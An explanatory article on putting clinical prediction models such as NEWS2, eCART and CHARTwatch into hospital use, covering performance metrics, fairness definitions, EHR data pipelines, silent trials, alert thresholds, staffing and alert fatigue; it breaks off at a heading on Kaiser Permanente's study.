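# Putting clinical prediction models into hospital and public health practice: workflow, trust, regulation and fairness

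## What a clinical prediction model is, and what it would mean for one to be fair

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained algorithm that turns a patient's data into a probability of a stated outcome within a stated time. Diagnostic models give the probability that a patient already has a condition, such as a malignant ovarian tumour. Prognostic models give the probability of a future event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years or a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Doctors were using such models long before anyone called them AI. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures are familiar examples. Researchers now publish thousands of new models a year. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for such research, cites at least 731 studies on covid-19 models alone in the pandemic's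 first year.

Most US hospitals run some of these models inside their electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patient data and clinicians write notes and orders. The models are meant to support decisions, such as whether to order another test or watch a patient more closely, and a prediction helps the patient only if it changes what someone decides.

### One problem, three kinds of model

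Early warning systems repeatedly score hospital inpatients and flag those likely to deteriorate. They are built in very different ways, so they illustrate the range of clinical prediction models well.

The simplest clinical prediction models need only a chart and a pen. To calculate the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which is widely used in Britain's National Health Service, a nurse takes six measurements: respiration rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each measurement adds up to three points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient on supplemental oxygen gets two more. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness, and a total of 7 triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The result is a number of points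 rather than a probability, but it serves the same purpose because each total corresponds to an observable rate of deterioration. Even a score this simple suits some patients better than others. The College says it should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies can respond differently to acute illness, and warns that it may be unreliable after spinal cord injury.

With access to the EHR, a computer can use more data and finer weights. Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each predictor *x* by a weight *b* learned from past patients, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

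p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

eCARTv2, an early warning system from 2014, works this way. Its developers fitted the weights to 269,999 admissions in three Illinois health systems.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, a machine-learned system, on its general internal medicine ward in 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it runs. Every hour a script pulls the list of current patients with their age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. It then cleans the data, because the hospital's records included errors such as a body temperature of 6,932 °C. A regression method in which a predictor's effect need not follow a straight line produces a risk score for each six-hour window. A logistic regression then combines that score with its change from the previous window and from the patient's baseline. If the result puts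 a patient in the high-risk group, the system sends a message to the phones of the ward doctors and the nurse in charge of the shift.

### What the performance figures mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 50 of 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate. That share is realistic because *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) puts it at up to 5% of hospitalised patients. Suppose also that a model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

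| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are therefore false, even though a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% sound good. False alarms outnumber true ones because most patients don't deteriorate. The model wrongly flags 10% of the 950 who don't, or 95 patients, and correctly flags 80% of the 50 who do, or 40 patients. The PPV drops quickly as the outcome becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

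When an alert goes off, clinicians need to know how likely it is to be true, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients who have the outcome and those who don't, and nobody knows which group a patient is in at the time of the alert. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call PPV more clinically relevant. At St. Michael's, clinicians asked for a ratio of about two false alerts to each true one. The developers chose a cut-off that aimed at a PPV of 40%, but in live use the PPV was 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one.

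All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system alerts someone or offers a service. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed patients. For eCARTv5, the machine-learned successor to eCARTv2, moving the threshold from 93 to 97 on a 100-point scale raised the PPV from 9.0% to 14.2% and cut sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%. (Those PPVs look low partly because Churpek and colleagues counted every score separately, often dozens per patient, and counted a hit only if deterioration followed within 24 hours.)

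Statistics alone cannot settle where the threshold belongs. Acting at a predicted risk of 10% amounts to accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one, which is a judgement about how bad a missed patient is compared with a wasted response. A measure called net benefit builds that judgement in, with *t* as the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

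If the model in the example flags patients at a 10% risk threshold, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true one. The net benefit is then (40 − 95/9)/1,000, or about 0.029, which is equivalent to finding 29 patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero and flagging everybody about −0.056, so by this measure using the model is better than either.

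Researchers mostly use the AUROC to compare models without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Churpek and colleagues, a team that includes AgileMD, the company with regulatory clearance for eCART, ran several systems on the same 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals. The original version of NEWS, a pen-and-paper score, reached 0.766, the eCARTv2 regression 0.775 and eCARTv5 0.834. The regression improved very little on NEWS. eCARTv5 improved rather more, though it also used trends in the vital signs and more recent training data.

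AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though patients at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which had nearly identical AUROCs (0.771 and 0.776) in a test on two million patients. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

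### Five meanings of "fair"

People who call a model fair to two groups of patients, divided by race, sex or income, may mean quite different things.

| Meaning | What has to match between the groups | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | Of patients who will have the outcome, the share flagged | Equal opportunity |
| Equal false-alarm rate | Of patients who will not have the outcome, the share flagged anyway | Predictive equality (together with equal sensitivity: equalised odds) |
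| Equal calibration | The observed frequency of the outcome at any given predicted risk | Calibration within groups |
| Equal access | The share of patients who get the service that the score unlocks, sometimes after adjustment for need | Demographic parity, equal allocation |
| Equal health benefit | The gain in health that comes from using the model | Equal outcomes |

Which of these matters most depends on how a mistake harms the patient. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) discusses several cases. When a ward's early warning system misses a patient, that patient loses the chance of rescue, so equal sensitivity matters most. When a flag leads to a biopsy, the harm comes from false alarms. The paper also argues for equal PPV, because clinicians who keep getting false alarms about one group may learn to discount every alarm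 about that group.

Their argument for equal access differs because it applies even to an accurate model. A hospital might predict which inpatients could go home soonest and send its few case managers to those patients to prevent delays. If patients from poor neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, the case managers will go disproportionately to richer patients. The predictions may all be correct, but the rule for assigning case managers based on them is unfair.

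A hospital usually has to choose among these meanings because, as *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) notes, it is generally impossible to satisfy conflicting ones at once. Reporting AUROC by group does not remove the need to choose. For eCARTv5, the AUROC was 0.833 in white patients, 0.831 in Black patients and 0.814 in American Indian or Alaska Native patients. These similar values are somewhat reassuring, but if a model halved the predicted risk of every Black patient, the AUROC among Black patients would not change, while a threshold shared across groups would miss many more of them. Papers on new models often do not address fairness at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on cardiovascular and covid-19 models and found none that reported a fairness metric.

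There is also an objection to making equality the goal at all. A developer can equalise two groups by making the model worse for the group it served better, which helps nobody. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, take this levelling down seriously and propose comparing health benefit instead. They extend the net benefit formula so that it includes how sick a group was to begin with:

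subgroup net benefit = (1 − π) + λ × (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients in the group

Here π is the share of the group who have the outcome and λ is how much of the risk the treatment removes. A group that scores 1 has no disease burden.

The researchers tested this on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, using a model that refers people with a five-year risk of type 2 diabetes of 15% or higher to a lifestyle programme. With no programme, white participants scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. A model that included ethnicity as a predictor raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. The researchers also tried referring a random 5% of people, which by construction gives both groups equal sensitivity, false-alarm rates and access. This narrowed the gap by 25, but only by making both groups worse off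 through unnecessary referrals.

This seems a strong argument against relying on the error rates alone. It is weaker evidence that such a model would make health more equal. The model closed only about a ninth of the original gap, and the calculation assumes that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group, which a hospital would need to check.

It is harder to decide what to do when a model works better for the disadvantaged group. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend the use of such models. They think the algorithm's decisions may well be unfair by the standard metrics, but that those decisions are the wrong thing to assess morally. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* is stricter and argues that any difference between groups needs ethical scrutiny, even one that favours the less privileged, although some differences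 matter more than others.

### From a fair score to equitable care

Health equity means that everyone can reach their best possible health whatever their social position. It is about what happens to people, whereas most tests of fairness assess what a model predicts about them. Research has focused heavily on the predictions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) examined 467 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* and found that all used retrospective data. Such data can show how a model would have performed, but rarely what clinicians would have done in response to its predictions.

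The electronic health record (EHR) supplies data, the model turns the data into a score, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert. A clinician then makes a decision, the patient does or doesn't receive care, and an outcome follows. Oversight, meaning the people who check the system and can change it or switch it off, covers every step.

Unequal treatment can enter at any of these points, even if the score is fair. Suppose the earlier model with 80% sensitivity performs identically in two groups of 1,000 patients, correctly flagging 40 of the 50 who deteriorate in each. If staff respond to 90% of the true alerts in one group and 60% in the other, 36 deteriorating patients get a response in the first group and 24 in the second. Comparing the scores would not reveal this difference. The size of the gap is hypothetical, but it is common for some alerts not to get the intended response.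 At St. Michael's, the protocol called for staff to check vital signs every four hours after an alert. More than a year after launch, they were doing this for about 74% of alerts in an average week.

Even a prompt response may help one group less because, as Rajkomar and colleagues point out, the recommended treatment may be less effective for some patients, particularly where researchers have never studied how its effects vary. Conversely, clinicians who know that a model is poor for a certain group may compensate by watching those patients more carefully. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still worsen patients' outcomes through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model predicts a poor outcome, doctors withhold treatment for that reason and the patient dies, the death makes the prediction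 correct in the hospital's statistics.

Some patients never have a model used in their care. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that a model may perform equally well in every group and still widen inequity if only well-resourced academic centres have it. Oversight can also be unequal, because patients harmed by a faulty model may lack the money, technical knowledge or political influence to detect the fault and get it corrected.

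## Getting a score from the patient record to the clinician

After buying or building a clinical prediction model, a hospital still has to connect it to its patient records. Software has to collect each patient's current data, convert them into the model's inputs, fill in missing values, run the model, send the score back and show it to someone who can act on it. A mistake at any step can make a good model useless, and it is easy to miss because a model given the wrong inputs still produces a score.

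### From the live record to a score

Hospitals usually keep the same patient data in at least two places. Clinicians use the EHR's live database, while researchers use a data warehouse, a copy that a chain of programs has cleaned and rearranged for large queries. At the University of Michigan, new entries took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, wanted daily scores, so they built a second route with a delay of less than eight hours. They chose the length of a typical nursing shift because nurses can take that long to enter non-urgent information. Some inputs can be updated less often than others. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, deployed a model that estimates the risk of death after surgery. They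 updated the list of patients booked for surgery every 15 minutes but the clinical inputs only every six hours, since these needed more processing and checking.

Live data can also have flaws that make them hard to use. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes a set of smart infusion pump records in which about a quarter had no valid patient ID.

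Next, someone has to match the hospital's codes to the model's inputs. The same blood test may have one code in the warehouse and another in the live database, and a different hospital may use a third. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most institutions mix standard vocabularies with local codes that have no direct equivalent elsewhere, so each conversion risks losing information. The matching also needs upkeep. During a Stanford test of the model in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an EHR update changed the names of medications. The model coped, but a program that doesn't recognise a drug's new name can easily treat the patient as not taking the drug.

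Some inputs will be missing whenever the model runs. CHARTwatch, the Toronto early warning system, divides patient data into six-hour windows. If a window has no new result for a measurement, the system reuses the patient's last result, or substitutes an average if there isn't one. It also gives the model inputs showing whether staff took each measurement in that window and how many hours have passed since the previous one, so the model can treat new results differently from reused ones.

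A deployed model also needs a rule for handling impossible values. CHARTwatch limits each measurement to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training data, which for temperature is 34.8 to 38.3 °C. This reduces a recorded temperature of 6,932 °C to 38.3 °C, but it does the same to a real fever of 40 °C.

The model then needs a trigger. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes Stanford's system for running its researchers' models, distinguishes two kinds. A timer might run the model on everyone in intensive care every 15 minutes, while an event, such as a doctor signing an order for a blood test, runs it on one patient. The trigger determines which patients get a score, so a model tested on all admissions may perform differently if the hospital runs it only when someone places a certain order.

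Finally, the software writes the score back to the patient record. It can appear as a column in the patient list, a row in the flowsheet (the grid where nurses record vital signs), a message in a clinician's inbox or an alert. At UCLA, patients who scored above 0.5 got a field in the EHR labelled "High Risk for Mortality". The developers had not designed the score as a probability, so a clinician shown only the number could easily have misread 0.5 as a 50% chance of death.

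### Why research data mislead

A research dataset contains patient records after staff have entered late measurements, corrected mistakes and added the diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals use for billing. In live use, a model has to make its prediction before much of this has happened. UCLA's original model of death after surgery used the procedure code, which in live use became available only after the operation. The team removed this code and other inputs, reducing the number of inputs from 58 to 32, and the AUROC fell from 0.925 to about 0.87. Part of that drop may be due to a change in patients, since the live version covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals, which treats sicker patients.

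Late data can change which model looks best. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models for a London hospital trust to forecast how many planned-surgery patients would need intensive care. The simpler model used routine clinical data. The fuller one added the booking form and the assessment that some patients have before surgery. These extra fields were 85–95% complete in the research data but only 45–55% complete in live data. The fuller model forecast bed demand at least as well as the simpler one at all three of the trust's sites on research data, but worse at all three on live data. The live test covered only 710 operations over three weeks, but the missing forms are a convincing explanation for the reversal.

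An empty field is also ambiguous. Hunter and colleagues point out that a patient with no diagnosis codes may have none of those diagnoses, or may have some that nobody has recorded yet.

At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues ran twelve models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. All twelve had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live data than on research data. But the research data ended in 2021 and the live test took place in early 2023, so patients and medical practice could have changed in between.

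Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate the two explanations. Their model predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They tested it on research data from 2019–20, on live data from 2020–21, and then on research data that they extracted afterwards for the same 2020–21 patients. The total loss of AUROC splits into a part due to time and a part due to the data route:

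(0.778 − 0.767) = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

The left side is the total loss, 0.011. The first bracket on the right compares the two years using research data and gives a slight gain of 0.005. The second compares research and live data for the same patients and gives a loss of 0.016. The switch from research to live data therefore accounts for the whole drop, although a difference this small could be due to chance. The passage of time affected the accuracy of the predicted probabilities more than the switch to live data did.

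Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two routes at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Differences in patients' medication history hurt the model's performance most. Replacing the live version of that history with the warehouse version raised the AUROC in the first half of the study from 0.769 to 0.787.

### The vendor's platform or an outside model

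All four hospital systems use an EHR from Epic, which, like other vendors, offers its own platform for running prediction models. A hospital that uses the platform has less to build and can share models with other hospitals more easily. But Corbin and colleagues found it difficult to use such a platform for models that a hospital's own researchers had trained, and Kim and colleagues add that it can be expensive and inflexible. Both papers come from the Stanford group that built an alternative, so they are not neutral, but the objection is plausible for a hospital that wants to run unusual models.

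A model that runs outside the electronic health record (EHR) needs a way to access the patient's data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format for requesting and sending health data. It defines types of record, such as Patient, Condition (a diagnosis) and Observation (a laboratory result or vital sign). A program can request a patient's potassium results and get back the values with their units and times, without knowing how the EHR stores them. US law requires wide support for FHIR, so a connection that uses it should be easier to move between hospitals.

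FHIR does not make record contents uniform. Kukhareva and colleagues note that US Core, the national minimum specification for FHIR, leaves substantial gaps in the detailed data that models need. Reading data through FHIR is also easier than writing it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system that was planned to write each alert into the record as a FHIR "Flag", which would appear as a banner on the patient's chart. But the open-source EHR it used did not allow outside programs to write any clinical records through FHIR.

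CDS (clinical decision support) Hooks lets the EHR call an outside service at certain points in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order. The service can fetch data through FHIR, run the model and return a "card", which the EHR displays with a short text and perhaps a suggested order or a link. Stanford used an older Epic mechanism that follows the same pattern of request and reply.

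Even an outside model depends on the vendor. Stanford's model could send inbox messages through Epic's ordinary interfaces, but needed access to Epic's modelling platform to fill a column in the patient list. Security reviews also take time. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of how hospitals adopt such systems, describes a University of Wisconsin project that screened clinical notes for signs of opioid misuse. Cybersecurity approval caused the longest delay, mainly because patient data had to pass between two companies' clouds. Once running, the system could produce an alert within minutes of a clinician entering a note.

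St. Michael's Hospital used a simpler setup for CHARTwatch. The model ran on a server inside the hospital's network, read the hospital databases directly and sent the results mainly by phone message and email.

### The silent trial, and how CHARTwatch went live

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while clinicians cannot see its scores. This tests the whole route from record to score, and can uncover very large failures, without affecting anyone's care. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that identifies obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

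Pou-Prom and colleagues began a silent trial of CHARTwatch in November 2019 and planned to launch the model four months later. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The new results were on a different scale, so the team rewrote the code to convert them. Earlier versions of the model had also used medication records and nurses' notes, but the connections to those databases were unreliable. The team dropped both sources, and the model performed just as well without them.

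When covid-19 arrived, the hospital rearranged the ward, moved patients to other units and set up new care teams. The software had to keep track of which patients to score and whom to notify through these changes, and the team extended the silent trial by six months. Data from those months also showed that false alarms could be a problem. Between January and May 2020 the PPV was 31%, already well short of the 40% target.

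CHARTwatch launched gradually, starting with two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020. The other teams followed over six weeks, then the nurses and the palliative care team. A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met weekly at first and later monthly. CHARTwatch training became part of the orientation for every new nurse on the ward and for about 100 trainee doctors a year. Pou-Prom and colleagues consider this work with users essential, but they studied a single hospital with no comparison group, so they could not measure how much it contributed.

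The team also planned for breakdowns. Each program emails them if it fails. If the hourly data extraction fails, the model can use data up to three hours old. For longer failures, the team wrote emails in advance to tell clinicians that the system was down and, later, that it was working again. Clinicians could not have inferred an outage from a lack of alerts, because CHARTwatch had none to send on almost one day in ten even when it was running. Over 584 days, it was down for 52.5 hours, or 0.4% of the time, including 20 hours of planned maintenance.

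Researchers conduct and report silent trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, researchers in the CANAIRI project are developing some, and the project's leader would like silent trials to become mandatory. There is also no agreed length for a trial. Pou-Prom and colleagues suggest that it should depend on how common the outcome is, how many systems supply data and what changes the hospital plans to make to those systems.

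### Ways of showing the score

| Display | Who sees it | When | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting pop-up | Whoever is using the patient's chart | When that person opens the chart or signs an order | The task on the screen, until the user responds |
| Column in a patient list | Anyone who opens the list | When they next look | Nothing |
| Page to a named person | The doctor or nurse holding the phone | Soon after the score crosses the threshold | Whatever that person is doing, including caring for someone else |
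| Daily email | A chosen person or team | When they read it, possibly hours after the score | Nothing, or very little |

A pop-up has the advantage of appearing while someone is working on that patient, but that person may not be the one who needs to see it. Kim and colleagues wanted doctors to estimate the result of a genetic test when ordering it, but found that a nurse or another member of staff usually placed the order. Because a pop-up would have missed the doctor, they used a hidden alert to detect the order and then emailed the doctor.

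A list doesn't interrupt clinicians, but someone has to look at it. At UCLA, the anaesthetist covering inpatient add-on surgery was supposed to check the list of high-risk patients on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. A voluntary survey attached to each case had a response rate of only 9.4%, too low to show how often anaesthetists consulted the list. They reported evaluating 260 cases and taking some action, such as ordering another test, in 35 of them.

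CHARTwatch sent its predictions in several ways because different staff had different decisions to make. Doctors got the phone messages about high-risk patients and could also see each patient's risk group, updated hourly, in the tool they used to organise their teams. Twice a day, the nurse in charge got an email covering the whole ward, in time to assign experienced nurses to the sickest patients for the next shift and avoid giving one nurse several high-risk patients. Email suits a staffing decision made every 12 hours, though it would be too slow for a patient who is deteriorating. Once a day, the palliative care team got a list of newly high-risk patients and asked their doctors whether a consultation would help.

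There is little evidence on which display works best. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews deployments with pop-ups, lists, links to sets of orders and team messages. The studies mostly compare a system with the care that came before it, and none compares two displays of the same score. In one surgical intensive care unit, for example, nurses who got a sepsis alert could page a doctor, a pharmacist and the nurse in charge to the bedside. The time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 hours, but both the page and the new practice of bringing the whole team together may have contributed.

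### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want a score that takes little effort to get. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians about VOCAL-Penn, an online calculator that estimates the risks of surgery for people with cirrhosis. The clinicians wanted few inputs, no unit conversion and a result in under a minute, and some wanted the EHR to fill in the laboratory values. Most were liver specialists at academic centres, and they were discussing a calculator that they choose to open, so their answers are a weaker guide to alerts that appear automatically.

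Automatic data entry also removes a check for errors, because a doctor typing in a temperature of 6,932 °C would notice the mistake. The system's developers have to replace that check with rules for impossible values and regular comparisons between the inputs and the chart.

A fast, convenient score is not enough if it doesn't help clinicians decide what to do. Deng, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026) that many researchers choose an outcome because the data are available and end up with a prediction that nobody can act on. The clinicians Khan and colleagues interviewed valued VOCAL-Penn's estimate of the risk of liver failure after surgery because it helped them plan postoperative care. CHARTwatch's phone messages included a link to the clinical protocol for high-risk patients.

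Clinicians who receive a score may still be unable to act on it. Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, reviewed 15 studies of clinicians' views in acute neurology. In one of them, doctors at two Ugandan hospitals liked the simple interface of a head-injury calculator but had difficulty providing the care that should have followed. Rich hospitals can have the same problem. Amusa and colleagues report that at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, case managers received a list of patients whom a model had identified as at high risk of readmission, but staff could offer extra help to only about a quarter of them.

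## Setting the alert threshold and staffing the response

Staff can act on only a limited number of alerts, as Duke found with its readmission model. The alert threshold determines how much work the model creates and how many patients it misses, so a hospital can partly avoid overloading staff when it sets the threshold.

### Matching the threshold to the staff

Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients, 16 of whom will deteriorate, and a response team with time to review 30 patients. The hospital can run its model at either of two thresholds.

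| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| Specificity | 88% | 95% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms | 46 | 19 |
| Total alerts | 58 | 27 |

The lower threshold produces nearly twice as many alerts as the team can handle. The higher one fits the team's capacity but misses four more deteriorating patients, whom a larger team could catch by using the lower threshold. Keeping the lower threshold and reviewing as many patients as possible could be even worse. If the team saw 30 of the 58 flagged patients in no particular order, it would reach only about six of the 12 who were going to deteriorate. Starting with the highest scores would solve this if all the alerts came at once, but they come in over hours and days, so the team has to choose whom to see without knowing whether a sicker patient will trigger an alert later.

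The table also shows what adding staff would achieve. At the higher threshold, the team finds one deteriorating patient for every three or four reviews. At the lower threshold, it does 31 more reviews and finds four more patients, or one for about every eight extra reviews. Whether the extra staff are worth the money depends on what the hospital can do for a patient it finds early and on what the reviewers would otherwise be doing.

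A hospital can use net benefit to put a number on this judgement and choose between the two thresholds. If a 10% risk justifies a review, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true one. The lower threshold has a net benefit of (12 − 46/9)/400, or 0.017, and the higher one 0.015, so the lower threshold is better. If only a 20% risk justifies a review, each false alarm counts a quarter as much, and the higher threshold is better, with a net benefit of 0.008 compared with 0.001 for the lower one. The two thresholds have equal net benefit when a review becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 13%.

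This calculation assumes that staff respond to every alert. A hospital that would review patients at 10% risk should prefer the lower threshold, but it cannot use that threshold if staff have time for only 30 reviews. The net benefit it would gain from the lower threshold is then a reason to hire more staff.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, accepted a similar trade-off with its early warning system, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The system sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%, a threshold that produces between 11 and 12 false alarms for each true one. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports one new alert a day for every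 35 patients, or about 11 a day in a hospital with 400 patients. The sensitivity is 49%, so the system misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

### Who answers the alert

The simplest arrangement is to send the alert to the patient's own nurse or doctor, who knows the patient and can act immediately, but has other patients and loses time to every false alarm. This arrangement is easiest to manage when alerts are rare. The University of California, San Diego, uses a deep-learning model called COMPOSER to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and shows its alerts to nurses in the EHR. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and Amusa and colleagues report that nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly.

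Kaiser has specially trained nurses screen the alerts remotely, and ward staff never see the scores. After an alert, the remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, which may include a transfer to intensive care, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff meet the programme's standards. There is time for these steps because the model predicts 12 hours ahead.

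With central screening, hospitals can catch some deteriorating patients they would otherwise miss because wards are short of staff. In the example above, suppose a central nurse reads the charts of all 58 patients flagged at the lower threshold and dismisses 28 of the 46 false alarms without dismissing any true ones. The response team then has exactly 30 patients to see, and it reaches all 12 who will deteriorate instead of eight. In practice, the nurse would also dismiss some true alerts.

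This staffing is also expensive. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock with no regular patients, and its 21 hospitals share the cost of the remote nurses. Escobar and colleagues accept that many hospitals may not be able to copy this. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a rapid response system costs a medium-sized US hospital more than $1 million over five years. In Japan, 2% of small hospitals had one, compared with 20% of large hospitals.

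A hospital can also send alerts straight to the rapid response team, so that ward staff don't have to decide whether to call. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, did this with the Epic Deterioration Index, an early warning score that comes with Epic's EHR. Among high-risk patients, the share of hospital stays with a call-out rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. A hospital planning such a system therefore needs to allow for about 50% more call-outs for these patients.

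A fixed protocol can specify what staff must do after an alert and by when, whoever receives it. Stanford used the same Epic score with a threshold of 65 out of 100. Its alerts went to the patient's nurse and doctor together, who then held a short structured meeting and worked through a checklist, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. For sepsis, US hospitals already have a national set of steps, some of which staff must complete within three hours. Duke built its Sepsis Watch model around rapid-response nurses, who follow high-risk patients on a mobile dashboard. Duke's compliance with the three-hour steps doubled after the launch. Time limits also let a hospital count late responses, which it cannot do if the alert only advises staff to consider a review.

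### Alert fatigue

Clinicians respond to fewer alerts when most of them prove unhelpful, a problem called alert fatigue. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke automated NEWS, the points score based on vital signs, and showed the alerts to ward nurses. Bedoya and colleagues (2019) counted 175,357 alerts at two hospitals, with some patients setting off more than 100 in 24 hours. Nurses ignored 86% of all alerts. The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change significantly at either hospital, with hazard ratios of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05). Amusa and colleagues cite other studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023.

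A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are making mistakes. If only one alert in five is true, as in the lower-threshold example, clinicians with perfect judgement would dismiss 80% of them. But frequent false alarms can lead them to dismiss true alerts as well. Suppose staff respond to 90% of true alerts at the higher threshold but only 60% at the lower one. They would reach about seven deteriorating patients at either threshold, but the lower one would create twice the work. To detect a fall in response to true alerts, a hospital has to measure the response separately for patients who went on to deteriorate.

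Waiting for more evidence before sending an alert can reduce false alarms. The developers of TREWS, a machine-learned sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, originally designed it to warn as early as possible. After feedback from clinicians, they changed the version at one hospital to wait until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This gives up some warning time to make the alert more credible. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, or about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Typically, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by the older type of sepsis rule had sepsis.

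### The Kaiser Permanente study

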